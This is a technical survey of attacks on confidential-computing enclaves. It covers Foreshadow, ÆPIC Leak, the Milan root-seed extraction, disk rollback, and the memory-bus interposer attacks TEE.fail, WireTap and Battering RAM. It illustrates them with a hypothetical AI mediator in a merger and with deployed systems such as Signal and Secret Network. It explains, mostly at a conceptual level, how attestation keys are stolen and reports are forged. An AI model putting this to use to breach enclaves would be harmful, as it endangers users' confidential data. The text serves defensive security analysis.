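The older SGX enclaves have the longest record of stolen keys. To save time, modern processors execute some instructions before checking whether the program may use the data, and discard the results if the check fails. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache. In 2018, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues used these traces in an attack called Foreshadow to read the memory of SGX enclaves, including the Intel enclave that held the machine's attestation key.

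Intel fixed the flaw, but researchers found other ways to extract the same kind of data. In 2020, an attack called SGAxe extracted attestation keys from machines that had Intel's earlier fixes. CrossTalk, published the same year, recovered a signing key from an enclave running on a different processor core.

In 2022, Pietro Borrello and colleagues showed that reading certain registers of the interrupt controller on some newer Intel processors returned leftover data from the caches. Their attack, ÆPIC Leak, needed no timing measurements and extracted encryption keys and SGX attestation keys within seconds. Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep transactions private, was among the systems exposed.

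Intel replaces compromised keys through a process called TCB recovery. The TCB, or "trusted computing base", is everything a user has to trust. New microcode has a higher version number, which the processor uses to derive new secrets. The updated machine then gets a new attestation key, and Intel marks the old version as out of date. This works only if owners install the update and verifiers reject machines that don't have it.

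### Why one stolen key affects other machines

Suppose the seller in the merger wants to send its ledger to an enclave in Frankfurt. A thief can get the ledger without attacking the processor there. The thief runs the mediator on an ordinary computer, writes a report that contains the right measurement and the thief's own channel key, and signs it with a key stolen from a server in another country. The thief then redirects the seller's connection to the ordinary computer. The seller's checks of the certificates, signature, measurement and channel key all succeed, so the seller sends the ledger to the thief.

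Early SGX attestation made this worse because its signatures hid which machine in a large group had signed. AMD's certificates identify the individual chip, but this helps only if the verifier knows which chips to expect.

For example, suppose that each of 200,000 servers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having lost its key. A seller that accepts only one particular chip runs just that risk. The chance that at least one key in the whole group has been stolen is

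1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

and a seller that accepts any genuine chip is exposed to all of them. The two companies can reduce this risk by asking the cloud company for a list of its chips, but they then have to trust the list.

An attacker who steals an attestation key can't decrypt past sessions, because each virtual machine's memory is encrypted with its own random key. The attacker can read only what victims send after the theft.

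### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't expose the keys of newer versions. Each chip contains a secret root seed. Slightly simplified, the secret *s* behind the attestation key for each firmware version follows from

s(255) = root seed, s(v − 1) = h(s(v))

where *h* is a hash function that nobody can reverse. Firmware of version 3 can calculate the secrets for versions 2 and 1, but not for version 4. A verifier can therefore demand a recent version, and a thief who has broken only the old firmware can't fake it.

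In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. With the root seed, an attacker can forge reports for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the chip that stores the boot firmware. Server management software can rewrite that chip remotely, so the attacker doesn't have to open the machine.

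The first step, called MilanLaunchy, loads firmware with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 and uses it to run the attacker's code on the security processor. Updates can't prevent this, because the code that loads the firmware is permanently built into the chip and still accepts the old version. The second step, called BadFuse, relies on AMD having blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but not from changing them. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use this to copy the seed.

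In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD calls the first step a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says the attack isn't possible on modern firmware. But the mitigation offers little protection when the attacker chooses the firmware. According to Shen and Qin, when they reported the second step, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed.

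This reply omits the main consequence. The 2021 fix protected users because a key from old firmware couldn't be used to fake new firmware, and the root seed removes that protection. An attacker can also buy a Milan server, extract its seed and use it against a verifier that accepts any Milan chip. A cautious verifier should reject all Milan chips, or at least accept only those with a known history. Shen and Qin didn't demonstrate the attack on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, which have an extra check that blocks its first step.

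### Restarting a negotiation

The host can also restart a mediator from an old saved state, which is called a rollback attack. SEV-SNP's page checks protect a running virtual machine's memory against this, but not its disk. The host can stop the enclave and restart the same program with an older copy of its files. Encrypting the files doesn't prevent this if the restarted program can get the same key, because the old copy was encrypted with that key too.

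Suppose the mediator allows the buyer three questions about the seller's lowest price. It saves its count of questions asked to disk, together with the seller's encrypted ledger. A host working with the buyer copies the disk before the first question and restores it after the third. The program then reads a count of zero and allows three more questions. If the host restores the disk twice, the buyer can ask the seven questions it needs to find the price to within one unit.

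Deletion fails in the same way. Even if the program erased the ledger after the talks failed, the host's copy still contains it, and the restarted program can open that copy. If two agents are negotiating, the buyer could run the whole negotiation once to see how the seller's agent bargains, then start again against an agent that has no memory of the first run.

A mediator that keeps everything in memory is much safer. Each new instance creates a new channel key, so it can't use recorded messages from the seller, and the seller would have to send its ledger again. But a key server that automatically releases the ledger to every enclave with the approved measurement would remove this protection. The protection also depends on the page checks, and a host that had used Fabricked to take control of the page table could presumably restore old memory.

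To detect old files, the program can use a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up. It raises the counter before each answer and saves the new value with its files. If the files show a count of zero and the counter is at three, the files are out of date. If the program answered first, the host could cut the power before the counter went up, and the buyer would get an extra question. When the counter goes up first, a power cut can only use up one of the buyer's questions without an answer.

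The counter must be stored where the host can't reset it. SGX once offered hardware counters, but they were slow and wore out after about a million changes. Neither problem would matter to a mediator that answers only three questions. ROTE, a system from 2017, instead keeps the counter in a group of enclaves on different machines, so an attacker has to compromise several of them.

An external ledger, such as a blockchain, can serve the same purpose. It also protects against a host that starts two copies of the mediator at once. Both copies will try to record question number one, but the ledger accepts only one entry with that number, and each copy answers only after its own entry has been confirmed. The host could show the enclave an old version of the ledger, so the enclave has to send a nonce with its request and check that the signed reply contains it.

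For a single merger, the seller can keep the count on its own server and sign a permission for each question. Each permission must specify one enclave instance and one question number, so that nobody can use it twice. The seller learns how many questions the buyer asks, but not what they are, and it has a strong incentive to count correctly.

### From the laboratory to the data centre

A laboratory attack shows that a protection can fail on particular hardware against someone with particular access, but not how often anyone uses such an attack on paying customers. The recent attacks differ a lot in what the attacker needs and how long users were exposed.

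| Attack | Tested on | Needed besides control of the hypervisor | Reported to manufacturer | Fix | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Three Intel Xeon generations | Nothing | November 2025 | Safer code inside the enclave | April 2026 |
| StackWarp | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hyperthreading switched on | March 2025 | Microcode, July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Fabricked | One AMD Zen 5 server | Modified boot firmware | August 2025 | Firmware, November to December 2025 | April 2026 |
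| Milan seed extraction | AMD EPYC Milan | Modified boot firmware | January and April 2026 | None for the seed extraction | May 2026 |

A large cloud company could meet all these conditions, but a single dishonest employee might not. Changing the boot firmware on a production server may require approval from colleagues and leave records. TDXRay is more worrying here because it needs only control of the host's running software.

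Customers also can't install most of the fixes themselves. They can only refuse to connect to machines whose attestation reports show a version below a set minimum. On 27 February 2026, six weeks after publishing the StackWarp flaw, AMD added the minimum version numbers that verifiers should require.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety. If a host used Fabricked to read the memory of a company's virtual machine, the company would see nothing unusual. TDXRay leaves traces, such as an unusual number of interruptions when the program accesses a page of memory. Hornetz and colleagues suggest monitoring for these from inside the virtual machine, but someone has to build and run the monitor.

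The host can read the companies' books only if it attacks while the books are in the enclave's memory or while it still has a usable copy of them. A flaw that researchers discover in 2026 therefore exposes a merger negotiated in 2025 only if someone already knew about the flaw and used it then. This is possible because the faulty switch behind StackWarp exists in every generation of AMD's Zen processors, which first appeared in 2017.

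## Attacks by those who can touch the server

AMD could fix StackWarp and Fabricked with updates, but no update can fix the attacks that researchers published in the autumn of 2025, because these exploit the circuits that encrypt the server's memory. The attacker opens the server and fits an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module that carries all the data passing between them.

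An attacker with physical access to the server's memory sees only ciphertext there. That ciphertext would have revealed very little with the encryption in Intel's first enclaves, but today's server processors use a weaker kind.

### Why servers use weaker encryption

Early SGX protected only a small part of the memory, 128 MB in the version that *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (2020) describes. The processor kept a version number for each piece of this memory and raised it with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the formula for this kind of encryption as

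ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(address, version)

where AES is a standard cipher that uses a secret key on the chip, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Since the version changes each time, writing the same value twice to the same address produces two unrelated ciphertexts. The version number also prevents replay, in which an attacker copies an old ciphertext and later puts it back.

An attacker could put back the old version number too, so the processor has to protect these numbers with further numbers, arranged in a tree whose top stays on the chip. If each version number covers 64 bytes and each node covers eight nodes below it, 128 MB of memory needs 7 levels and 1 TB needs 12. The processor may have to check every level for a single read.

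Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers in 2021. As *SecScale* (2024) explains, the new processors used AES-XTS, a method designed for disks, and gave up replay protection in return for speed and size. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, put the gain at 1 TB of encrypted memory instead of 512 MB. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP use the same method or a close relative. Leaving out the key again, it works like this:

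ciphertext = E(address, data)

Without a version number, the encryption is deterministic, so equal data at the same address always gives equal ciphertext. The same weakness let the host track variables on AMD chips.

### What repeated ciphertexts reveal

Suppose the mediator in the merger goes through both companies' customer lists and writes "renewed" or "cancelled" for each customer to the same memory address. The buyer has bribed a technician to fit an interposer. The buyer already knows which of its own customers renewed, and the program happens to process those customers first.

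| Customer | What the buyer knows | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's first | renewed | 9C41 |
| Buyer's second | cancelled | 27F0 |
| Seller's first | nothing | 9C41 |
| Seller's second | nothing | 27F0 |
| Seller's third | nothing | 27F0 |

The buyer can't decrypt anything, but it now knows that two of the seller's three customers have cancelled.

AES encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, so the attack works only if the rest of the block stays the same. The secret value must also have few possibilities, because the attacker needs a list of their encrypted forms. A whole cryptographic key has too many, but programs often split a secret number into small pieces while they calculate with it. For example, a program signing a message may take a secret number four bits at a time and look up each piece in a table of 16 entries. An attacker who knows the encrypted form of each entry can recover the number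 piece by piece. In the signature schemes that Intel and many websites use, the attacker can then calculate the signing key from this number and the finished signature.

The usual programming precautions don't prevent this. The tokenizer that Hornetz and colleagues built hides which memory addresses it accesses, and well-written cryptographic software also keeps its running time independent of the key. Neither precaution hides whether the content at an address has changed.

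### Three attacks in the autumn of 2025

Two teams published three attacks within a month. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory modules.

| Attack | Published | Memory | Enclaves attacked | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 30 September | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | 30 September | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
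| TEE.fail | 28 October | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation key from fully updated Intel machines, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to change the signals on their way to memory so that two different addresses lead to the same physical location. The same team had achieved this in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM, and manufacturers responded with firmware that checks for such duplicates when the server starts. The new interposer begins redirecting addresses only after startup, so the check doesn't detect it. Intel acknowledges that the attack can read and write anywhere in SGX-protected memory and can access attestation keys.

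WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive eavesdropping attack. The researchers compiled a dictionary of ciphertexts, much like the buyer in the example, and used it to recover an attestation key. With that key they could forge SGX reports that passed Intel's own verification software. Recovering the key took less than 45 minutes, according to the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Its author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that itself relies on enclaves.

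TEE.fail extends WireTap to DDR5, the memory that current servers use. Earlier researchers had put the price of equipment for listening to a memory bus at about $170,000. That figure comes from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), in which Lee, Jung and colleagues observed which memory addresses an SGX enclave used. For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 by buying outdated instruments second-hand, and they argue that a hobbyist could do the same.

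On Intel machines, SGX and TDX attestation both depend on a single Intel enclave, which holds the key that certifies the machine's other attestation keys. This enclave keeps its data in the same deterministically encrypted memory as any other enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted its key from machines with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's attestation service gives. They could then sign reports for any program on any computer. As the Ritual essay describes, one forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still got the "UpToDate" status.

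Intel's usual remedy, an update that replaces the keys, doesn't help much here because the new key ends up in the same kind of memory, where the attacker can take it the same way.

AMD's attestation keys don't lie in main memory, so the attack on AMD was more limited. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor. The feature that hides ciphertext on newer AMD chips was no obstacle, since it hides the ciphertext only from the host's software. The attacker in this case needs the victim's virtual machine to be running on a server within reach. (Thieves can get the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors through software, as Shen and Qin showed.)

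These are laboratory results on the researchers' own machines, but the manufacturers don't dispute them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as covered by the research.

### How unprotected programs passed Nvidia's check

Chuang and colleagues also ran programs without any protection while passing attestation for Nvidia's confidential mode, and they didn't have to break a graphics processor to do it.

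A customer checks two reports, one from Intel and one from Nvidia. Nvidia's report shows that a genuine graphics processor in confidential mode has answered the customer's nonce, but not which computer the processor is attached to. To establish that, the customer relies on the agreed program in the virtual machine, which is supposed to open an encrypted link to its own graphics processor and not work without one. The customer's only evidence that this program is running is Intel's report.

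Suppose a thief with a stolen Intel key poses as the mediator. The thief passes the seller's nonce to a protected graphics processor in another computer and gets a genuine report back. The thief then forges an Intel report that the agreed program is running. Both signatures are valid, so the seller sends its ledger to an unprotected machine.

Chuang and colleagues did this with two applications, one of which was a front end for a language model. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could also forge the signed records from Duddu and He's mediator and from Chantasantitam and colleagues' property attestation, since both prototypes rely on Intel TDX.

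### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD reply that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel says, as it did in a 2021 paper, that AES-XTS offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. It therefore doesn't plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Its white paper on TDX also excludes physical replay from the attacks TDX is meant to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures and refers to a table in the SEV-SNP documentation.

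Manufacturers promise some protection against physical attackers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption is meant to stop a thief who removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere. Their promise excludes attacks that use devices attached to the running machine.

Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator, yet the manufacturers expect the operator to guard the hardware. The usual descriptions of enclaves encourage this use. Schneier (2025), for instance, writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave separates who runs the chip from who secures it, and that it can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customer computes. Readers are unlikely to infer from this that the protection doesn't cover attacks by the provider's own technicians, who have physical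 access to the server.

The Ritual essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential virtual machines until 2025. She thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the need to trust the host, and that enclaves are meant to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

The proposal for a confidential mediator assumes a machine that its own operator can't read. Neither Intel nor AMD offers one if the operator is willing to open the case, and both manufacturers stated in advance that their protections exclude such physical attacks.

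### Who can reach the machine

In the merger, the mediator would probably run at a large cloud company. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to the right server and collect the data, which is difficult without colleagues noticing. But guards are little help against an attacker already authorised to be there, and TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible attackers, and adds that Battering RAM leaves no trace. An employee who controls the host's software could more easily use an attack like TDXRay, which requires no visit to the server.

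A small company that specialises in mediation might instead own its servers and rent space for them in somebody else's data centre, an arrangement called colocation. The data centre's guards keep strangers out, but they let the mediation company's staff in to work on its servers. The two companies using the service would then have to trust those staff, however good the building's security is.

The buyer can also attack by taking the key from an Intel server of its own. It could then redirect the seller's connection and impersonate the mediator, or persuade the seller to use a mediation service that the buyer secretly runs. Guarding the real mediator's data centre would not prevent either attack.

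### Stronger memory encryption

Returning to version numbers would remove the cause but requires new chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption circuits through microcode, so the servers now in use will remain vulnerable for as long as they run. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) sees no realistic prospect of a robust hardware fix in 2026.

Intel's newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode. According to *TME-Box* (2024), the processor stores a short check value with each 64 bytes of data and recomputes it when reading. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. It doesn't protect against eavesdropping on memory traffic, because equal data still gives equal ciphertext. It also doesn't prevent replay, because an attacker can put back old data together with its old check value. Keeping a mediator's count of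 the buyer's questions in memory is safer than keeping it on disk, but someone who can write to the memory modules could still reset it.

*Secure Scattered Memory* proposes a different design that splits data into shares and does prevent replay. In its tests, the design ran about 10% slower than AES-XTS. That would be acceptable for a merger negotiation, but no manufacturer sells a chip that uses it.

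Programmers can make listening harder by mixing a fresh random number into every sensitive value before they store it. They would have to do this throughout the mediator, including the language model, and it still wouldn't protect Intel's attestation enclave, which the two companies can't rewrite.

### Proving where a machine is

Until better chips arrive, a customer can insist on a machine that attackers can't reach, but ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. Google, for example, publishes the firmware binaries for its confidential virtual machines. According to the Ritual essay, anyone can start this firmware on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

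The simplest remedy is for the cloud company to sign a certificate for each of its chips' serial numbers. The seller then checks that the number in the attestation matches one of these certificates. This works even against a thief with a stolen key, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, and the cloud company has never signed a certificate for the chip in the thief's own server.

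Several versions of this idea exist:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | In AMD's specification, for SEV-SNP only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Software available, for SGX and TDX only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Prototype for Intel, AMD and Arm |
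| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a second security chip | Prototype on Intel TDX in Google's cloud |
| Proof of Cloud registry | Independent witnesses | Only inspection by people in operation |

Intel's method has advanced most recently. According to the Ritual essay, from the first half of 2026, the software wasn't yet available, but by September Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping it with its attestation tools. Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same principle using ordinary web-style certificates and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. Arm's version ran only in an emulator, because no Arm hardware of this kind was on sale.

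Microsoft's Azure signs evidence that a virtual machine runs in Azure. In the first half of 2026, Google did not sign equivalent evidence for its ordinary confidential virtual machines, although it was reportedly working on this. It did sign attestations for a more restricted service that runs packaged programs.

Rezabek and colleagues want evidence that also covers the software beneath the virtual machine. Many servers contain a trusted platform module, a separate security chip that records what software the machine started. The cloud company certifies this chip, and the verifier compares the chip's record with the measurements in Intel's report. A dishonest host could run the enclave at home and fetch the record from an honest machine in the cloud. To prevent this, the stricter version of the method locks the module's signing key to the measured host software and includes a hash of the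 matching public key in Intel's report.

The proof that this works assumes that the attacker can't forge hardware signatures. An attacker who has extracted an Intel key with TEE.fail can forge them, so the seller would still need to check the chip's number against a list.

The Proof of Cloud registry, a separate project with a similar name, is meant for machines whose operator can't or won't sign a certificate. Members of an alliance inspect the hardware in person, and adding a machine takes a majority vote. Inspecting chips one at a time is slow, but two companies with billions at stake need only one inspected machine.

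All of these methods require the seller to trust whoever signs. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who reach an organisation's own machines or tamper with them before delivery. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain from such an attack. That argument is reasonable for most mergers, but less so if the cloud company is bidding for the seller or if a single employee could take a bribe.

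### Restricting which machines may take part

The strictest approach is to name the permitted chips in advance. This matters most for blockchain networks that used to admit any machine with a valid attestation. WireTap advised against admitting machines on attestation alone, and the networks that published a response to the attacks either already had additional entry requirements or added them.

The two companies can do this more easily than a network can. They choose one server, have someone they both trust inspect it, and reject every other chip. They should also avoid adding spare machines. If several operators run the same calculation, a single honest one can expose a false result, but each additional operator that holds the ledger could leak it.

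Splitting the secret between enclaves at two cloud companies avoids that trade-off. If each enclave held a random-looking share of the seller's lowest price, a technician with an interposer at one company would learn nothing about the price. The enclaves would then need secure multi-party computation, which is fast enough to compare two prices but probably far too slow to run a language model that reads the buyer's and seller's books.

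## The record of deployed systems

Several services already process people's secrets in enclaves, and some have for years. None hosts negotiations between rival AI agents, but their users face much the same problem as the two companies in the merger. Their histories also show how operators reacted when the protection failed, which laboratory attacks can't show.

### How Signal learned not to see address books

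When someone installs the messaging app Signal, the app has to check which of their contacts also use it. Signal, a non-profit, doesn't want to see the address book. *Technology preview*, by Signal's founder moxie0 (2017), explains that phones originally sent a shortened hash of each number, which Signal's server compared with the hashes of its users' numbers. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so anyone could hash them all and find the match, as with a hashed price.

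Signal published its server code, which did not store these hashes. But users couldn't check that the server was running that code, and a hacker or a government might have changed it. So in 2017 Signal built a version that runs in an SGX enclave. The phone checks the enclave's attestation and sends its contacts' numbers over an encrypted channel, and the enclave returns the matches.

If encrypted memory had been the only protection, whoever controlled the server could have worked out the contacts on each user's phone. The fast way to look up a phone number is a hash table, in which the number determines where the program looks. The server's operator can't read the enclave's memory, but can use the operating system to see which addresses the enclave accesses. The operator also knows where each user's number is stored, because the server supplies the list of users. Even without that knowledge,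 the operator could find the locations by sending queries and watching where the enclave looked. The list of users was also too big for SGX's protected memory and had to stay outside it, which made the enclave's accesses even easier to observe.

Signal's engineers reversed the search. The enclave puts the contacts from many phones into a small table, then reads the complete list of users from start to finish and checks each user against the table. The operating system sees the same pass through the list whichever contacts the phones have sent.

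The small table needs protection too, because a normal program writes each contact straight to its place, which shows an observer which places are full. Signal's enclave instead goes through the whole batch of contacts for every place in the table, writing the contact if it belongs there and a dummy value if it doesn't. With 5,000 contacts, every place receives 5,000 writes.

A tiny amount of information still leaks to the operating system. Each place holds at most 12 contacts, so if 13 users correspond to the same place, the batch can't contain all of them. The leak doesn't reveal which ones are missing.

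### The cost of hiding memory accesses

Reading the whole list for every batch is slow, and Signal pays for computing time out of donations. In 2022 it switched to Path ORAM, a published method that keeps moving data around so that the addresses reveal nothing useful. As gconnell (2022), in *Technology Deep Dive*, describes, the enclave stores its data in a tree and assigns each item to a random leaf. The item can lie anywhere on the path from the top of the tree to that leaf. To read an item, the enclave takes these steps:

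1. It copies the whole path into a small temporary store.
2. It reads through the entire store to find the item.
3. It assigns the item a new random leaf.
4. It writes the items back along the same path and keeps any that don't fit until later.

Looking up the same number twice therefore produces two unrelated patterns.

For a billion users, the tree has about 30 levels, and finding a number by repeatedly halving the range takes about 30 steps. Each step reads 30 positions and writes 30, so a lookup needs

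30 × (30 + 30) = 1,800

memory accesses, compared with a billion for a full scan. gconnell concedes that this is too simple, because the enclave also has to plan where to put everything back. The comparison also leaves out that the old design read the list only once per batch. With 10,000 contacts in a batch, a billion reads come to 100,000 per contact, and Path ORAM saves a factor of about 56 instead of 555,555. Neither of Signal's posts gives measured running times or server costs.

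A mediator with a large collection of documents could use the same method. Duddu and He's prototype reads every record for every query, much as Signal used to.

### Mistakes in Signal's enclave code

Hiding the memory accesses didn't protect Signal from ordinary programming errors. CyberInsider reports that researchers at V12 found two critical flaws in the contact discovery code. The first let the host start two workers on the same part of the user list, and V12 used the interference between them to read any of the enclave's memory. The second was a gap between checking an object and using it. The host could pause the enclave in that gap and substitute its own object, which let V12 run code inside the enclave.

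V12 could use either of two flaws in Signal's enclave to extract the private key for the enclave's encrypted connections. A malicious host with that key could pose as the enclave and decrypt the address books that phones send. V12 tested the attacks on hardware matching Signal's production servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Signal has since fixed both flaws.

Signal had taken most of the precautions a careful operator can take. It publishes the code, anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurement, and the phones check the attestation. These steps help establish that the server runs the published program, but the flaws were in that program.

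In 2017, moxie0 expected the design to withstand even an attacker who attached equipment to the server's memory. That probably no longer holds on the newer hardware. Ecosyste.ms lists the current version of the code as "ContactDiscoveryService-Icelake", and Ice Lake is Intel's name for the Xeon generation that WireTap and Battering RAM attacked. The attacker would still have to get into one of Microsoft's data centres.

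Contact discovery is also easier than a merger because, at least in the original design, only the phone's owner had a secret. Anyone could find out whether a number belonged to a Signal user by adding it to an address book, so the program didn't have to protect the list of users from the people querying it.

### One key for a whole blockchain

Secret Network is a blockchain with private transactions. Its nodes, the computers that run the network, decrypt these transactions only inside SGX enclaves. Every enclave holds the same master secret, the consensus seed, from which the keys to all private transactions derive. Any node can therefore process any transaction, but a thief who breaks one node's enclave can decrypt every private transaction, a weakness that Phala, a competitor, pointed out.

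*How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers extracted the seed in 2022. They bought a PC with a processor vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and registered it as a node by following the network's ordinary instructions. The PC then held an encrypted copy of the seed, and the researchers broke their own enclave to read it. To prove they had the seed, they signed a message with a key derived from it, and they report that they then destroyed the main network's key material. For the test network, they set up a website that decrypted any transaction a visitor chose.

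By then the flaw was well known. Its discoverers had told Intel in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022, and attack code was available. But Intel's attestation service still accepted machines without the fix, to give manufacturers time to distribute it. Intel first planned to reject such machines from March 2023 but brought the date forward to 29 November 2022. The researchers looked at six earlier SGX flaws and found that computer makers had taken almost two months to release updates.

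Secret Network stopped registering nodes on 4 October. In the eight weeks before that, anyone with a suitable PC could have obtained an encrypted copy of the seed without special skill. Decrypting the seed does take skill, but an attacker who kept a copy could still do it today and use the seed to decrypt transactions from that period.

Anyone with the seed could decrypt every private transaction and all stored program data since the chain began. A blockchain's records are public and permanent, so nobody could withdraw the encrypted data. A thief could not take most funds directly, but could study users' finances, trade ahead of their transactions, or steal digital assets that rely on a hidden key.

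### Did anyone else take the seed?

Secret Network (2022) said it was confident that no data had leaked. In an upgrade on 2 November, it had removed the vulnerable nodes, which were fewer than 5% of the total, and deleted their secrets. Only about 20 vulnerable machines had joined since August, including the researchers' own, and the network could trace nearly all the others to participants it knew.

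These figures cover only machines that registered openly. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes another route, which leaves no trace on the blockchain: an attacker who already runs a healthy node uses it to make a copy of the seed for a vulnerable PC. Secret Network called such offline attacks possible in theory but not plausible, without giving its reasons. The researchers concluded that nobody can know for certain whether one had happened. Their argument is better, because the registration records would look the same after a careful theft. An ejected operator could also have made a backup before the network deleted the node's secrets.

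In response, the network limited new nodes to server hardware and began work on a way to replace the seed. A new seed protects only later transactions, so users could only reconsider what others might know from the earlier ones.

The seed came under attack again in 2025. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network and receive its seed. Chuang and colleagues attached an interposer to a node and read the private key that the node uses to receive the master key. Their attack did not involve Intel's attestation enclave, so it would have worked even if the attestation keys had been perfectly protected.

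This time Secret Network acted before the attack became public. It suspended new registrations, drew up a list of trusted nodes and replaced the seed, although it had no evidence that the old one had been stolen. It then planned to admit machines in Microsoft's cloud automatically and to require a vote on all others.

### Rival traders in BuilderNet

On the Ethereum blockchain, specialists called block builders decide which transactions go into the next block and in what order. A builder can profit from seeing orders early. If a customer is willing to pay up to $102 for a token that costs $100, the builder can buy it first and sell it to the customer for almost $102, which traders call front-running.

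BuilderNet puts this work inside Intel TDX virtual machines so that the operators can't see the orders. According to BuilderNet's launch announcement, two parties were then building 90% of Ethereum's blocks. The research company Flashbots ran the first release with the firms Beaverbuild and Nethermind. According to BuilderNet's documentation, users can check the attestation before they send orders. For version 1.6, BuilderNet (2025) published the expected measurements of its Azure image and source code from which anyone can build an image with the same measurements.

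Of the live systems described here, this one is the closest to a confidential mediator. Competing traders give their secrets to a shared program, which returns a single result. But the program applies fixed rules to orders and doesn't have to interpret contracts. Most of the secrets also expire quickly, because Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds and an order in a block is public. An order that never gets into a block may still reveal something about a trader's strategy.

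In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and front-run its users without detection. They estimated that millions of dollars in value passed through BuilderNet each month.

Flashbots replied that the attack had targeted a non-production instance in a laboratory. Operators of the real network must use approved clouds, and a forged attestation isn't enough to join because BuilderNet also checks a list of permitted IP addresses. Flashbots therefore saw no need to change anything.

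Both accounts can be true. An operator who can open the server can cheat, and Flashbots prevents this by deciding who may operate a server and where. Traders have to trust those decisions, and they would have trouble noticing a breach because a slightly worse price can have many other causes.

In August 2026 Intel disclosed four more TDX problems potentially relevant to Flashbots, two of which affected software that Flashbots doesn't use. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) called the other two irrelevant to BuilderNet because the system has no untrusted privileged users, but said its hosts would get the updates shortly as a precaution. If "users" includes the people who run the hosts, this argument depends on trusting the people an enclave is supposed to guard against.

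### Networks that host agents

Some blockchain companies also rent out enclaves where customers can run AI agents. An agent that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, for example, needs protection from the owner of the machine, who could otherwise take the money. Phala offers such a service, based on Dstack, which Ritual also uses.

According to the essay on permissionless enclaves, Phala gets its machines from ordinary hosting companies, which did not yet sign certificates for those machines in the first half of 2026. After TEE.fail, Phala (2025) told customers they were still fully protected, but acknowledged that attestation alone doesn't prove where a program runs. Phala is one of the platforms behind the Proof of Cloud registry. Oasis, another blockchain that uses enclaves, announced a joint effort on Proof of Cloud with Secret Network and two other projects.

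An agent can also be exposed through the software that checks attestations for it. Automata's version, which is available on 11 blockchains, accepted a forged report on a test network in TEE.fail. The essay mentions ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, among the projects that lose their guarantees if they rely on Automata's check alone. Several projects that use Automata add their own restrictions, such as a list of approved measurements.

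These services protect one customer's agent from the machine's owner. They could serve as a base for a mediator, but two rivals would still need an agreed program, limits on its output and control over updates.

### Why open networks are the hardest case

In the merger, both companies can agree on one server and have someone inspect it, but in a network that anyone may join, an attacker can supply the server. The attacker can choose hardware with a known flaw, skip the updates and fit an interposer at home, where no guards or colleagues would notice. If the network then accepts the machine's attestation, it sends the secret to the attacker's machine. When all nodes share one secret, as in Secret Network, every new node adds another copy that could be stolen.

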